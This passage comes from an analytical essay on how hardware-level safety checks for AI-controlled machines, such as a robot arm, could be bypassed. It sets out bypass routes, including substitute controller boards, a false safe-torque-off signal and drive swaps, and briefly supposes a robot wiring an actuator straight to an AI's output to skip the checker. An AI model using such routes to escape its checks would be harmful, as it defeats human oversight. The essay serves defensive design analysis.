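The proof ends at the module's output and does not model the motor or cable. At best, it establishes that whatever the checker lets through meets the rule. Safety also requires that the motor act only on what the checker lets through. For this, Wang and colleagues assume that the AI runs on a physically separate device and attacks only through software and networks. Hardware attacks are outside the paper's scope.

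They give an example of what this leaves out, in which a robot solders an actuator's control circuit to the AI's output. The wire carries the AI's commands straight to the actuator, so the AI never needs the 256-bit key. They calculate that guessing the key would take about 6 × 10^47 years, even if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor. On the laboratory arm, a plug might be enough, and a person could connect it instead of a robot.

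The experiments tested only the software, without a vehicle. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, planned routes on grid maps and succeeded in 90% of runs on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 maps and 10% on 7 × 7 maps. When the module rejected each step that left the road and prompted the model to try again, it succeeded every time. Linux did not load the module or the rules after Wang and colleagues altered them. When an unauthorised program tried to open the file that represented the actuators, Linux blocked it and logged the attempt.

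### What a replacement board avoids

Secure boot, TrustZone and signed rules all protect the software on one board. An owner can bypass all three by connecting the drives to a different board. The original controller's checker may still be unaltered and its signatures valid, but that controller no longer controls the drives.

The prototypes above were not built to resist a substitute board, so we have to estimate the effort of fitting one from what it requires. The owner needs access to the cables, a board that can send setpoints in the format the drives accept, and software that converts a path into joint angles for this particular arm. The software is probably the hardest part, because it requires the arm's exact dimensions, gear ratios and calibration. Someone with experience in robotics could work these out and publish them. The job is harder if the drives have their own safety inputs,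 because the substitute board would have to satisfy those too.

Replacing a faulty controller is a normal repair for the technician, who may carry a spare. The invoice for a new board looks the same whether or not the board contains the checker. An owner who fits a substitute may leave scratches, a broken warranty sticker, or a gap in the original controller's log. If he later reconnects the original, the gap may be the only remaining evidence of the swap.

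A designer can make substitution harder by having the drives accept only setpoints signed by the original controller. This gives an attacker a reason to steal the signing key, whose safety depends on the trusted execution environment that holds it. Two attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, suggest that such a key may not be safe from someone with physical access to the machine. Both used inexpensive hardware placed between the processor and its memory to get past protections, including memory encryption, in the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors. TEE.fail also recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation reports, and someone with such a key could forge a report that a machine was running approved software.

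These attacks required physical access and considerable expertise, and they do not apply directly to the arm. TrustZone does not by itself encrypt memory outside the chip, so a controller that keeps a key in that memory could be easier to attack than a server. A small microcontroller like the one Longari and colleagues used keeps its program and data on the chip, so an attacker would have no external memory connection to intercept and would have to get the key out of the chip another way.

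### Triton, openpilot and DJI

None of the following devices requires a proof, but each had a check that somebody attacked, modified or withdrew.

The Triton malware of 2017, which Lanotte and colleagues mention, targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the process down if conditions become dangerous, and they are separate from the controllers that run it. Putting the checker in a separate box did not keep attackers away from it. If engineers can reprogram a safety controller over a network, so can anyone who gains control of an engineer's computer. Lanotte and colleagues therefore require that their boxes have no internet or USB access and that nobody can reconfigure them while they run.

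Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that owners install in their own cars. Separate safety firmware limits the commands that its driving software can send to the car, including how sharply it can steer. Like a proof gate, this design puts a small checker below a large program that nobody can fully verify. But the firmware's source code is public, so an owner with some programming skill can relax a limit and install the modified version, and others can install that version without understanding the code. Public code makes it easier for outsiders to find mistakes in the checker, but it doesn't stop owners from replacing the checker unless the hardware also refuses software that the maker has not signed.

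DJI, a Chinese drone maker, came closest to Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a drone that will not fly where it shouldn't. For years its drones enforced no-fly zones around places such as airports. In 2025 DJI replaced this enforcement in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. Nobody had to open a drone or steal a key, and secure boot would not have stopped the change, because it came from DJI, which signs the software.

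Wang and colleagues' separate signing keys partly solve the problem. If an aviation authority held the key for the rules, a maker could not simply replace a no-fly rule with a weaker one. But the maker would still sign the module that applies the rules, so it could issue a new version that ignores them. To prevent that, the authority would have to approve the software as well.

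## What does a check in the motor drive or power electronics prevent, and how is it bypassed?

An owner can bypass a check in the controller by connecting a different board to the drives, because the drives act on setpoints from anything plugged into them. A check in the drive prevents this, because the motor gets no current until the drive has processed the setpoint, whichever board sent it.

*Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026) describes a service robot with no such check in its motor drive. The robot's main computer caps the number of pulses in each motor command, but the motor's firmware accepts any 16-bit number, up to 65,535. Another computer on the same line could therefore send commands far above the cap. The messages also carry no error-detecting code, so the firmware can't detect a corrupted number. The paper proposes putting the cap in the firmware.

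That helps only while the firmware is intact. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, warns that attackers who take over a low-level controller can override the planner's commands and disable the drive's own limits. Signed firmware makes this harder. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips, notes that disturbing the supply voltage can make an unprotected chip accept an unsigned program, and anyone with the drive on a workbench has the access this attack needs. So it matters whether a limit is in the drive's firmware or its circuits.

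### How a drive makes torque

A typical robot motor has three sets of windings around a rotor. The drive has a direct-current supply and six transistors, one pair for each set of windings. In each pair, the upper transistor connects the windings to the positive side of the supply and the lower one connects them to the negative side. The drive switches the transistors thousands of times a second so that the currents in the three sets rise and fall one after another. This makes the magnetic field rotate, and the field pulls the rotor round.

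*SafeGen* (2026), a paper on faults in safety-critical chips, simulates a common design that regulates a motor's torque through one component of the measured current. A positive value propels the motor and a negative value brakes it.

If the switching stops, the torque stops. A transistor that fails and stays on can't restore it, because a constant current does not make the field rotate. *Safe Torque Off*, a guide for machine designers from the drive maker Control Techniques, explains that such a current soon grows large enough to blow a fuse. Permanent-magnet motors, which are common in robot arms, are a partial exception. If two particular transistors fail together, the rotor can jerk once, by up to 360° divided by the number of magnetic poles. With eight poles and a 100-to-1 gearbox, that would turn the joint by up to 0.45° and move a gripper half a metre away by about 4 millimetres.

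### Safe torque off

Many industrial drives have a safe torque off function, defined in the international standard IEC 61800-5-2. It prevents the switching signals from reaching the transistors, whatever the drive's main software is doing.

In Control Techniques' version, the signals cross an insulating gap as light from small LEDs, which draw their power from a separate 24-volt input. When that voltage disappears, the LEDs go dark and the transistors stay off, even if the processor is still producing a correct switching pattern. The function uses no software because relying on the processor would require proof that no error in its program or circuits could ever keep the motor running.

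Other makers use variations on this. A design from Texas Instruments (2022) blocks the pulses to all six gate drivers and disables their power supply. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* describes two separate channels, one for the three upper transistors and one for the three lower ones, either of which can stop the motor alone. Electronic Specifier's *Reference design implements safe torque off functionality* includes another option, in which a hardware signal stops the microcontroller from generating pulses, but this depends more on the microcontroller than cutting the gate drivers' power does.

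Control Techniques gives the probability of a dangerous fault in its circuit as 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one fault in about 140,000 years of continuous use. The circuit is simple enough for engineers to analyse every part, and every signal that can produce torque must pass through it. It therefore nearly meets two of Anderson's three conditions for a checkpoint. It doesn't meet the third, protection from tampering, because its designers were guarding against broken parts, not the machine's owner.

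### A proof checker on the enable input

In an ordinary factory, a safety controller connected to something like an emergency stop button supplies the 24-volt signal, as in SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*. A proof checker could replace the safety controller and supply the voltage only after accepting a proof.

This could work well for a machine whose only dangerous act is starting, such as a pump that must not run until a valve is closed. It works less well for the robot arm, because the input can only allow all movement or none. Once the checker accepts a proof about a path to the rack and switches on the voltage, the drives can produce torque and will follow any path the controller sends, including one into the strip where a person works.

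The checker would therefore also have to monitor the setpoints or the joint angles, and cut the voltage if they left the approved path. But Control Techniques' input can take up to 20 milliseconds to respond, and interruptions of 1 millisecond or less have no effect on it, so that safety controllers can test the line. If the arm gets a new setpoint every millisecond, it could receive 20 before the torque disappears. A gripper moving at one metre per second would travel 2 centimetres in that time.

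It would then keep going, because the motor can no longer brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the function as a way to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. An arm holding a heavy load might also fall. A separate mechanical brake can hold the arm, but *From bits to atoms* warns that a brake applied at high speed may damage the machine or make it drop the load.

The input is also easy to fool because it responds to a voltage regardless of the source. Control Techniques warns that a single wiring fault that energises the input can defeat the function, and recommends shielded wires or a second channel. Aerotech's drive reports a fault if its two channels don't change together. These measures guard against accidents, but someone can still deliberately supply a false signal that satisfies both channels. This would take access to the terminals, common parts, basic electrical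 skill and probably a few minutes. People can defeat the guards on ordinary machines for the same reason. The bypass might leave no log entry, only altered wiring.

A designer could instead build the check into the gate drivers, so that a plain voltage can't enable them. The gate drivers don't have the data to evaluate a proof about the gripper's path, but they could require a signed message from a checker higher up, renewed every few milliseconds, and switch off when the messages stopped. An owner would then need the signing key or a different power stage to bypass the check. The designer would also have to plan for late messages, because the arm would lose torque mid-movement.

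### What a drive can't calculate

A drive that checks only its own joint has to allow for the worst case at the other joints. We can calculate how much this restricts a simple arm that moves in a plane and has two links, each half a metre long. Suppose its safety rule limits the tip to 0.25 metres per second.

Let *r* be the distance in metres from the base to the tip. If the first joint turns at *ω*₁ radians per second, it carries the tip around the base at *rω*₁. The second joint, turning at *ω*₂ relative to the first link, moves the tip at 0.5*ω*₂. The tip's total speed *v* is greatest when the two movements point the same way, so:

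*v* ≤ *r*|*ω*₁| + 0.5|*ω*₂|

When the arm is fully stretched out, *r* is 1. Neither drive has data on the arm's posture or the other joint's speed, so each drive's speed limit must be low enough for a fully stretched arm with the other joint moving at its own limit. If both joints have the same limit *ω*, 1.0*ω* + 0.5*ω* must not exceed 0.25, which gives a limit of 0.167 radians per second.

A controller that reads both joint angles can calculate *r*. If the tip is 0.3 metres from the base, the condition becomes 0.3*ω* + 0.5*ω* ≤ 0.25, so each joint can turn at 0.31 radians per second. The controller can allow a higher speed if it also accounts for the directions of the two movements. For links of this length, the exact speed is *v*² = *r*²*ω*₁² + *r*²*ω*₁*ω*₂ + 0.25*ω*₂², which raises the limit to 0.38 radians per second.

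The difference is larger when only one joint moves. The table shows how long the first joint takes to turn the arm 90° with the second joint still and the tip 0.3 metres from the base.

| Data available to the check | Speed limit for the first joint | Time for a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the first joint only | 0.167 radians per second | 9.4 seconds |
| Distance from base to tip | 0.31 radians per second | 5.0 seconds |
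| Distance from base to tip, and speed of the second joint | 0.83 radians per second | 1.9 seconds |

So the arm takes about five times as long to make the same safe movement if the check is in the drives. The designer could divide the allowance differently, for example by giving the first joint 0.1 radians per second and the second 0.3, but that only moves the delay from one joint to the other.

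Folding a robot arm makes its speed less dangerous but its force more dangerous, because the same joint torque produces more force at a shorter distance. If a motor produces 0.1 newton metres of torque per ampere, a 5-ampere limit and a 100-to-1 gearbox cap the joint's torque at about 50 newton metres, ignoring friction. With the second joint held rigid, the first can then push sideways with 50 newtons when the tip is one metre from the base and 167 newtons when it is 0.3 metres away.

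These limits can make a collision gentler, but they don't keep the gripper out of the strip. At 0.25 metres per second, it can move 30 centimetres into the strip in 1.2 seconds.

A check near the hardware can catch attacks that a check on overall behaviour misses. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) simulated a car's emergency braking system and falsified its reading of the relative speed of the car ahead. The braking controller compensated and the car avoided a collision, so its behaviour looked normal. A separate monitor still detected the attack, because the reading had changed by more than 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second. A motor drive could similarly reject readings from its joint's angle sensor that jump further than the joint can move between readings.

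### The Therac-25

Limits like these can save lives when the software above them is wrong. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave patients massive overdoses.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. One part of the software had already set up the beam for X-rays, but another part positioned the equipment in the beam's path for electrons. The software apparently had no check that the two settings matched. The machine displayed an obscure error message and reported that it had delivered too small a dose, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations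 suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. The same error killed a second patient at the same centre that spring.

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error. Leveson and Turner describe how Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, and Borger traced the blown fuses to the error that had caused the deaths in Tyler. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on.

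These circuits could work without information about which treatment the doctor had prescribed or which key the operator had pressed. But they also hid the software error, because a blown fuse gave people little reason to suspect the program. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, which lacked these circuits and relied largely on software for protection. The Therac-20's safe record had depended partly on the circuits. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software alone.

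Nobody in these accidents was trying to bypass a check, but a person who replaces a drive that has built-in limits with one that has none makes the same change to a single arm. Any faults that the old drive was blocking then become dangerous. A drive that records every command it blocks would at least make those faults visible before someone removes the drive.

The Therac-25 case is also a reason to be careful with claims about failure rates. In September 1985, after an earlier overdose, AECL modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. It told the hospital that, according to its analysis, the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The machine overdosed a patient there in December, and the staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of that assurance. Control Techniques' figure is easier to believe because it concerns a small circuit made of parts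 with known failure rates.

The lesson has been only partly learned. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson looked back after 30 years and found that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

### Power electronics that protect themselves

Software cannot override some protections in power electronics. The most common kind prevents the two transistors in a pair from being on together, which would short-circuit the supply. Texas Instruments (2019) notes that a software fault can turn both on, and many gate-driver chips contain logic that blocks this.

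A check in the driver chip can hold even against someone who controls all the software. In *IHM16M1 how to override interlocking protection?*, a question on the STMicroelectronics forum, Jeffrey1 (2026) wanted to turn on both transistors briefly for research on a new kind of power converter. He controlled all the firmware, but the driver chip on his board blocked the overlapping signals. Another user confirmed that the chip's design prevents both transistors from being on at once, and suggested a different type of driver, but warned that Jeffrey1 would probably destroy some parts. Jeffrey1 concluded that he would have to build his own inverter, the circuit that turns direct current into alternating current.

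Researchers are developing broader protection for solar inverters, whose power stages resemble those of motor drives. Solar Builder's *Solar inverter cyber security strategy that improves system monitoring* describes a controller board from Alan Mantooth's group at the University of Arkansas. Hardware logic on the board overrides any control program that would short-circuit the supply. The board also has two processors, one running the inverter and the other running a simulated copy of it. Engineers can try new firmware on the copy first, and if it causes problems, the board can return to an earlier version. Mantooth put the extra cost at about $100 per inverter, and his group was testing the idea on a mock solar farm. A firmware update can't change the hardware logic, but the tests on the simulated copy are software.

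Detection also has to lead to action. pv magazine's *solar inverters can detect cyberattacks but no one sees the signal* (2026) quotes a specialist named Konstantinou, who wants communication standards to include checks of an inverter's firmware. He regards the remaining obstacles as political and commercial, not scientific.

Protection that is independent of the software can still be under the user's control. imperix, which makes controllers for experimental power converters, offers a circuit that detects excessive voltage or current in as little as 0.8 microseconds and then blocks every switching signal. That is much faster than a proof check, but the user sets the thresholds and can turn off the separate emergency interlock from a front-panel menu. This makes sense in a laboratory, where the circuit protects the user, but the check in a proof-gated device may be meant to restrain the user.

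All these circuits enforce rules about voltages, currents and switches. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes a little further and proposes simple circuits near a vehicle's actuators that limit thrust and bring the vehicle to a safe state if communication fails. These circuits would not contain a map either, so they could limit a drone's thrust but not where it flies.

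### Replacing the drive

The motor itself does not prevent a bypass. Its windings are copper wire, and they produce the same torque from a given current whichever drive supplies it. A standard motor will therefore run on another maker's drive if the voltage, current rating and angle sensor are compatible.

No published trial seems to have timed such a swap on a robot arm, so its difficulty has to be estimated from the work involved. The owner has to reach the motor and sensor cables and needs a suitable drive for each joint he wants to free. He also has to enter the motor's characteristics and tune the drive, since a badly tuned joint may shake or overheat. This probably takes someone with motor control experience hours rather than weeks. A beginner would need longer, unless somebody had published the settings for the same arm.

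The angle sensor may be the hardest part. Some sensors use a format that only their maker's drives can read, so the owner also has to replace the sensor or find an adapter. If the new drives can't accept commands from the arm's controller, he has to replace that too. A maker could also design the parts to reject substitutes, but the windings would still respond to any suitable current.

Many newer arms have sealed joints that combine the motor, gearbox, sensor and drive in one housing. The owner can't unplug the drive from outside, because the cables between it and the motor are inside the housing. He can open the housing and install a different board that fits the cramped space without overheating, which takes more skill than swapping a separate drive. Or he can replace the whole joint with another of the same size and strength, which requires more expensive parts.

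A sealed joint may be easier for the technician to replace, because she can unbolt the old unit and fit a new one without tuning the motor and drive separately. If a compatible joint without a check is on the market, sealing does little to stop her.

The following comparison is an estimate based on these designs, not the result of a test.

| Place of the check | What has to change | Skill needed | Likely trace |
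|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-torque-off input | Source of the enabling signal | Basic electrical work | Altered wiring |
| Drive's firmware | Program or settings, or the whole drive | Use of service software, or experience with firmware | Changed version or settings |
| Gate drivers | Power stage or the whole drive | Experience with motor control | Different drive in the cabinet |
| Sealed joint | Internal board or the whole joint | Electronics and mechanics, or an ordinary repair | Opened housing or new serial number |

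### Physical limits as a backstop

If any drive can be replaced, a designer might look for limits that survive the replacement. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware bounds on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. He compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips in response to current alone.

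Young gives two reasons for not relying on software alone. The first is that an AI may be unable to verify that it has understood its instructions. He treats ambiguous terms as variables with two possible meanings, and instructions as constraints on those meanings. Deciding whether any consistent interpretation exists is then NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a proposed solution is quick to check, so this result is a weaker objection to proof gates than to an AI that polices itself.

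His second reason is that no specification can completely capture a concept like "harm". If *H*(*O*) measures the uncertainty about what counts as harm, and *S* is the specification, the information that *S* provides is *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*S*), where the second term is the uncertainty that remains once *S* is known. This information is less than *H*(*O*) whenever some uncertainty remains. The argument therefore assumes that the specification leaves some cases open, which is plausible for harm but false for a rule such as "the tip must not exceed 0.25 metres per second". Physical limits avoid the problem by enforcing narrow rules, but they allow every harm that those rules don't cover, such as an arm pouring acid on somebody while moving slowly and gently.

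Young presents a research agenda and has not built a device. He suggests working with robotics laboratories to map which safety limits of existing robots are physical and which depend on software. This is a useful first step because the two are easy to confuse. For example, a current limit in a drive's settings can look like a physical limit even though it can be removed by changing the setting.

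Mechanical limits are harder to lose by accident. A small motor overheats if a new drive forces too much current through it for long, and a low supply voltage restricts its speed. A steel stop bolted to the base could keep the first joint from swinging the arm over the strip where a person works. It would enforce the arm's original rule without sensors, proofs or software, though it would keep the arm from reaching part of the bench that is safe. An owner could remove the stop with a spanner or a saw, but anyone beside the arm could see that it was gone.

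## Can a device be made useless without its check?

An owner can replace a motor drive because the motor's windings respond to any suitable current. A designer might therefore try to make the arm unusable without its checker. How well this works depends on what the checker contributes to the arm's movement.

| What the checker contributes | Example on the arm | What a bypass requires |
|---|---|---|
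| Permission | A voltage that enables the drives | A new connection |
| Information | A key that decrypts the control program | Extracting or reconstructing the information |
| Part of the energy path | The transistors that feed the motor | Another path for the energy |

A check that only gives permission is the easiest to replace, because the machine already has everything else it needs to run. A false 24-volt signal can satisfy a safe-torque-off input, and a signed message protects the machine only while the part that verifies the signature stays in place.

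Withholding information the device needs looks more promising. Suppose the checker holds the arm's calibration data and releases them only after accepting a proof. Each drive needs the angle between its sensor's zero mark and the rotor's magnets in order to time the currents correctly. If that angle is wrong by *δ*, measured so that one pair of magnetic poles spans 360°, the torque falls to cos *δ* times its full value. An error of 90° leaves no torque, and a larger one pushes the joint the wrong way.

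But the owner can find the angle by trial. Eight values spaced 45° apart always include one within 22.5° of the correct angle, and cos 22.5° is 0.92, so one of them gives at least 92% of the full torque. The angle therefore provides about 3 bits of secrecy, compared with 128 or more for a cryptographic key. Engineers who install ordinary drives routinely measure this angle.

The motor can run without the 128-bit key that decrypts its original program. Nobody can guess that key, but the owner can run a different program and measure whatever the physics of the arm requires. Any secret too long to guess belongs to a part he can replace. He loses the quality of the original software, which matters much more for a planner than for a program that regulates current.

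A checker in the energy path has to carry the current itself. If it only operates a switch in the supply cable, the owner can bridge the switch with a piece of wire. If it controls the power stage, the owner needs another drive to bypass it. Both methods work because the owner can reach the wires on the motor's side of the checker. To prevent this, the designer would have to enclose everything from the checker to the motor's windings, so that nobody could feed in energy after the check. Nuclear weapons are the most complete known example of this approach.

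### Strong links and weak links

Early American nuclear weapons were safe in storage because crews kept a capsule of nuclear material separate until shortly before use. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in safety because the weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it. When a bomber crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, its bomb could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

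In the late 1950s designers began to seal the material inside weapons so that they were ready at once, and relied on switches instead. Many of these switches were driven by small motors that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a loose wire in a crash could supply the same voltage. An accident could therefore imitate the permission signal, much as it could with the 24-volt input on a motor drive. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs. A single switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives.

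Engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety systems, then tested how parts behaved in fires and found that circuit boards and wires failed unpredictably. They developed a design that did not depend on them. The components needed for detonation sit inside an exclusion region, behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy. A barrier that always blocked this energy would make the weapon useless, so the barrier includes a gateway called a strong link. The strong link blocks the energy until it receives the right signal, then lets it through.

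Plummer and Greenwood describe two versions in which the strong link is part of the path. In one, a pair of strong links contains the two halves of a transformer, and no substantial energy can cross between them until pieces of ferrite, a magnetic material, move into place. In the other, an explosive pellet sits out of line between the detonator and the main charge. An extra wire to the strong link's input would not move the ferrite or the pellet.

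The signal that opens a strong link is a pattern, often of 24 events, each of which can take one of two forms. A random source would have one chance in 2^24, or about 17 million, of producing a 24-event pattern, and would get only one try because a single wrong event locks the mechanism. Faults are rarely random, because a damaged circuit tends to repeat itself. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) explains how designers choose patterns that such repetition is even less likely to produce.

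A hot enough fire could still melt the barrier. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that is needed for detonation and fails before the strong link does. It is often a capacitor containing a material that melts at a fairly low temperature. When the material melts, the weapon becomes inoperable while its barrier is still intact.

The official standard allows at most one chance in a million of a nuclear detonation per accident. Weaver explains that designers reach such figures by combining independent subsystems. If two subsystems each fail once in a thousand cases, both will fail together once in a million. This calculation does not apply to deliberate attacks, because the failures are no longer independent when someone who has defeated the first subsystem goes on to work on the second.

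Mueller and colleagues state that the strong link's pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, and steel teeth inside the mechanism typically encode it. Anyone who can send the pattern can open the link, which was never meant to stop such a person.

### Permissive action links

The permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes it as a device that prevents arming or launch until somebody enters a prescribed code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because the US government did not fully trust the allies who held them.

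Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together what he could learn without a security clearance about permissive action links (PALs), the code locks on nuclear weapons. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon disables itself after too many wrong attempts. One weapons designer said that bypassing a PAL should be extremely hard. Early PALs could be bypassed with difficulty, but the newest type apparently cannot be bypassed.

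Public sources do not describe how PALs make a weapon useless without the check, but Bellovin offers two hypotheses. A PAL may operate switches in the high-voltage path to the detonators, perhaps by supplying a key that the strong links need to read the weapon's sensors. Alternatively, the instructions that control the firing sequence may be encrypted. He doubts that designers could hide much in the timing of the detonation, because physics allows few possible values. A motor's calibration angle also has too few possible values to make a good secret.

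| Feature | Basis | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion region and strong links | Published by Sandia | Part of the energy path |
| Weak links | Published by Sandia | Failure before the barrier gives way |
| Code with limited attempts | Public descriptions of PALs | Permission |
| PAL switches in the high-voltage path | Bellovin's inference from several hints | Part of the energy path |
| Encrypted firing instructions | Bellovin's hypothesis | Information |

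Bellovin concludes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work. He advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use must take and block it. This is Anderson's complete mediation, plus the requirement that nobody can build a second path.

He also expects that the device doesn't store the secret needed to arm it, so taking it apart does not reveal how to arm it. A designer could copy this by having a distant server send the arm a new code for each approved movement. Nobody could then extract the codes in advance, but a substitute drive could move the arm without them.

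The people who operate a lock can also defeat it. The military at first opposed PALs, resenting the implied distrust and fearing that the locks would make weapons less reliable. Bellovin reports that the launch code on American strategic missiles was once 00000000, which would keep out very few people on any lock. In a separate message, *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objected that a note about this code had confused PALs with other use-control systems.

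### What guards add

Locks are only one of the protections for nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense, at least two trained and screened people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. Screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview. Sensors and patrols detect intruders, barriers delay them, and armed forces recapture the weapon if the barriers fail. Some weapons also destroy their own critical parts when they detect interference.

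An earlier manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is enough if help is coming. A lock succeeds when

time to bypass > time to detect + time to respond.

If guards notice an intruder after 5 minutes and reach him 15 minutes later, a lock that takes an hour to defeat is strong enough. But nobody will detect or stop the arm's owner in his own garage, so he can defeat even a lock that takes a hundred hours by working on it in the evenings for several weeks.

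Replacement parts are also harder to get for a nuclear weapon than for a robot arm. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links as tiny parts produced at a government plant in Kansas City and assembled by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. A thief can't order a substitute firing system, let alone the nuclear material. A robot arm's motor is an ordinary industrial product, so an owner who can't get past the lock can build a system without it.

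Adding this kind of dependence to existing designs was slow, even with government money. Weaver notes that only half the American stockpile had the new safety system by 1990, more than two decades after engineers recommended it. Some older weapons had no room for strong links. The maker of an arm would likewise find it much easier to build the checker into new joints than to add it to joints already sold.

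### How a device refuses a part

Consumer products use a cheaper form of dependence called pairing, which ties a part to one device so that the device rejects a substitute. In a simple version, the device compares the part's serial number with a stored one, so anyone who can copy the number onto a new part can bypass the check. In a stronger version, the device sends the part a random number, and the part uses a secret key to calculate its answer. Replaying an old answer doesn't work because the next random number will be different. Someone replacing the part has to extract the key, move the chip that contains it to the new part, or register the new part with the maker's software.

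Independent repairers have sometimes managed to move the chip. On the iPhone 13, released in 2021, face recognition stopped working if an outside repairer replaced the screen. Skilled repairers could keep it working by transferring a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one, which required a microscope and experience with fine soldering. Apple later removed the restriction with a software update.

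Cars and tractors usually require new parts to be registered with software. Action News Jax's *The right-to-repair debate is reaching performance cars* describes control modules that a mechanic has to code to the car's identification number with factory software, which European brands sell by subscription. Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, had the only software that could perform every electronic repair on its machines, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Deere gave it only to authorised dealers. A farmer could buy and install an electronic part but still have to wait for a dealer to pair it with the machine.

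### How far the law limits pairing

Oregon went furthest in 2024, with a law that forbids makers of many consumer devices to use pairing to disable a working replacement part. It does not cover vehicles or farm machinery. Later laws elsewhere have been more limited. Texas's law took effect in September 2026, but it lets makers require remote authorisation before a part works, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), a trade group's guide for repair shops. Kansas's 2026 law applies only to equipment made for sale there from July 2027.

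These laws have had little force so far. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. Bode (2026) reports what he describes as the first lawsuit in Colorado. A repair company there has sued the makers of payment terminals, meeting cameras and film equipment, alleging that they withheld parts, manuals and software.

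Competition law has achieved more for tractors. In July 2026 the FTC and five states announced a ten-year settlement with Deere. It requires Deere to offer farmers and independent repairers the same resources as its dealers, including the ability to pair new electronic parts and to restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Mondaq's *Right To Repair Alert* adds that the order, which needed a court's approval, also covers future tools once half of Deere's dealers have them.

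The makers' main argument against wider access is safety. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law that gives owners and independent shops access to a vehicle's diagnostic systems without the maker's authorisation. Carmakers responded that the law conflicts with federal vehicle safety law and raises cybersecurity risks. According to National Law Review's *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (2026), the appeal judges suggested that the two sides look for a technical solution, but the state's attorney general declined mediation. The case was still undecided in August 2026.

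Repairers reply that they want only the access that dealers already have. This is a strong answer when the danger comes from the software tool, because thousands of people already have access to a tool used in every dealership. It is weaker when the part itself is dangerous, since a counterfeit brake controller can fail no matter who installs it.

The maker of a proof-gated arm could let anyone pair a new drive, as long as the drive contains an approved checker. Owners and independent technicians could then repair the arm without removing its protection. An order like Deere's would seem to permit this, because it requires that they be treated the same as dealers, and dealers couldn't pair a drive without a checker either. A law like Oregon's raises a harder question, because a court would have to decide whether a drive without a checker is a working replacement part.

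The emissions provision shows a risk, though. If dealers have a tool that restarts a machine after a safety shutdown, an order for equal access makes that tool available to every owner. The maker of a proof-gated arm would therefore have to leave out any such override, even for its own technicians.

### What dependence costs the owner of an arm

Suppose a new controller costs 1,000 euros and each of the arm's six drives costs 300 (these prices are invented). If the check is in the controller and the drives accept any setpoint, the parts for a bypass cost 1,000 euros. If the drives are paired with the original controller, the owner has to replace them too, which raises the total to 2,800 euros. Pairing the angle sensors as well might add 100 euros per joint, for a total of 3,400 euros. The owner also needs the time and skill to do the work.

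So pairing more than triples the price of the parts in this example, and bypassing the check now requires rebuilding the arm's electronics instead of working on one plug. That would probably deter an owner who is merely annoyed by a refusal, but the motors, gearboxes and metal links remain usable.

The price of a comparable arm without a checker limits how much pairing can raise the cost of unchecked movement. If such an arm sells for 3,000 euros, the owner can buy it instead of bypassing the gated arm's check. Dependence can push the cost above that price only if arms without a checker are scarce, or if the checker controls something the owner can't buy elsewhere.

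## How often do owners and technicians defeat built-in safeguards?

It is hard to predict how many owners would go to the trouble and expense of bypassing the arm's check. The closest evidence comes from simpler safeguards on factory machines, diesel trucks, cars and insulin pumps.

### Guards on factory machines

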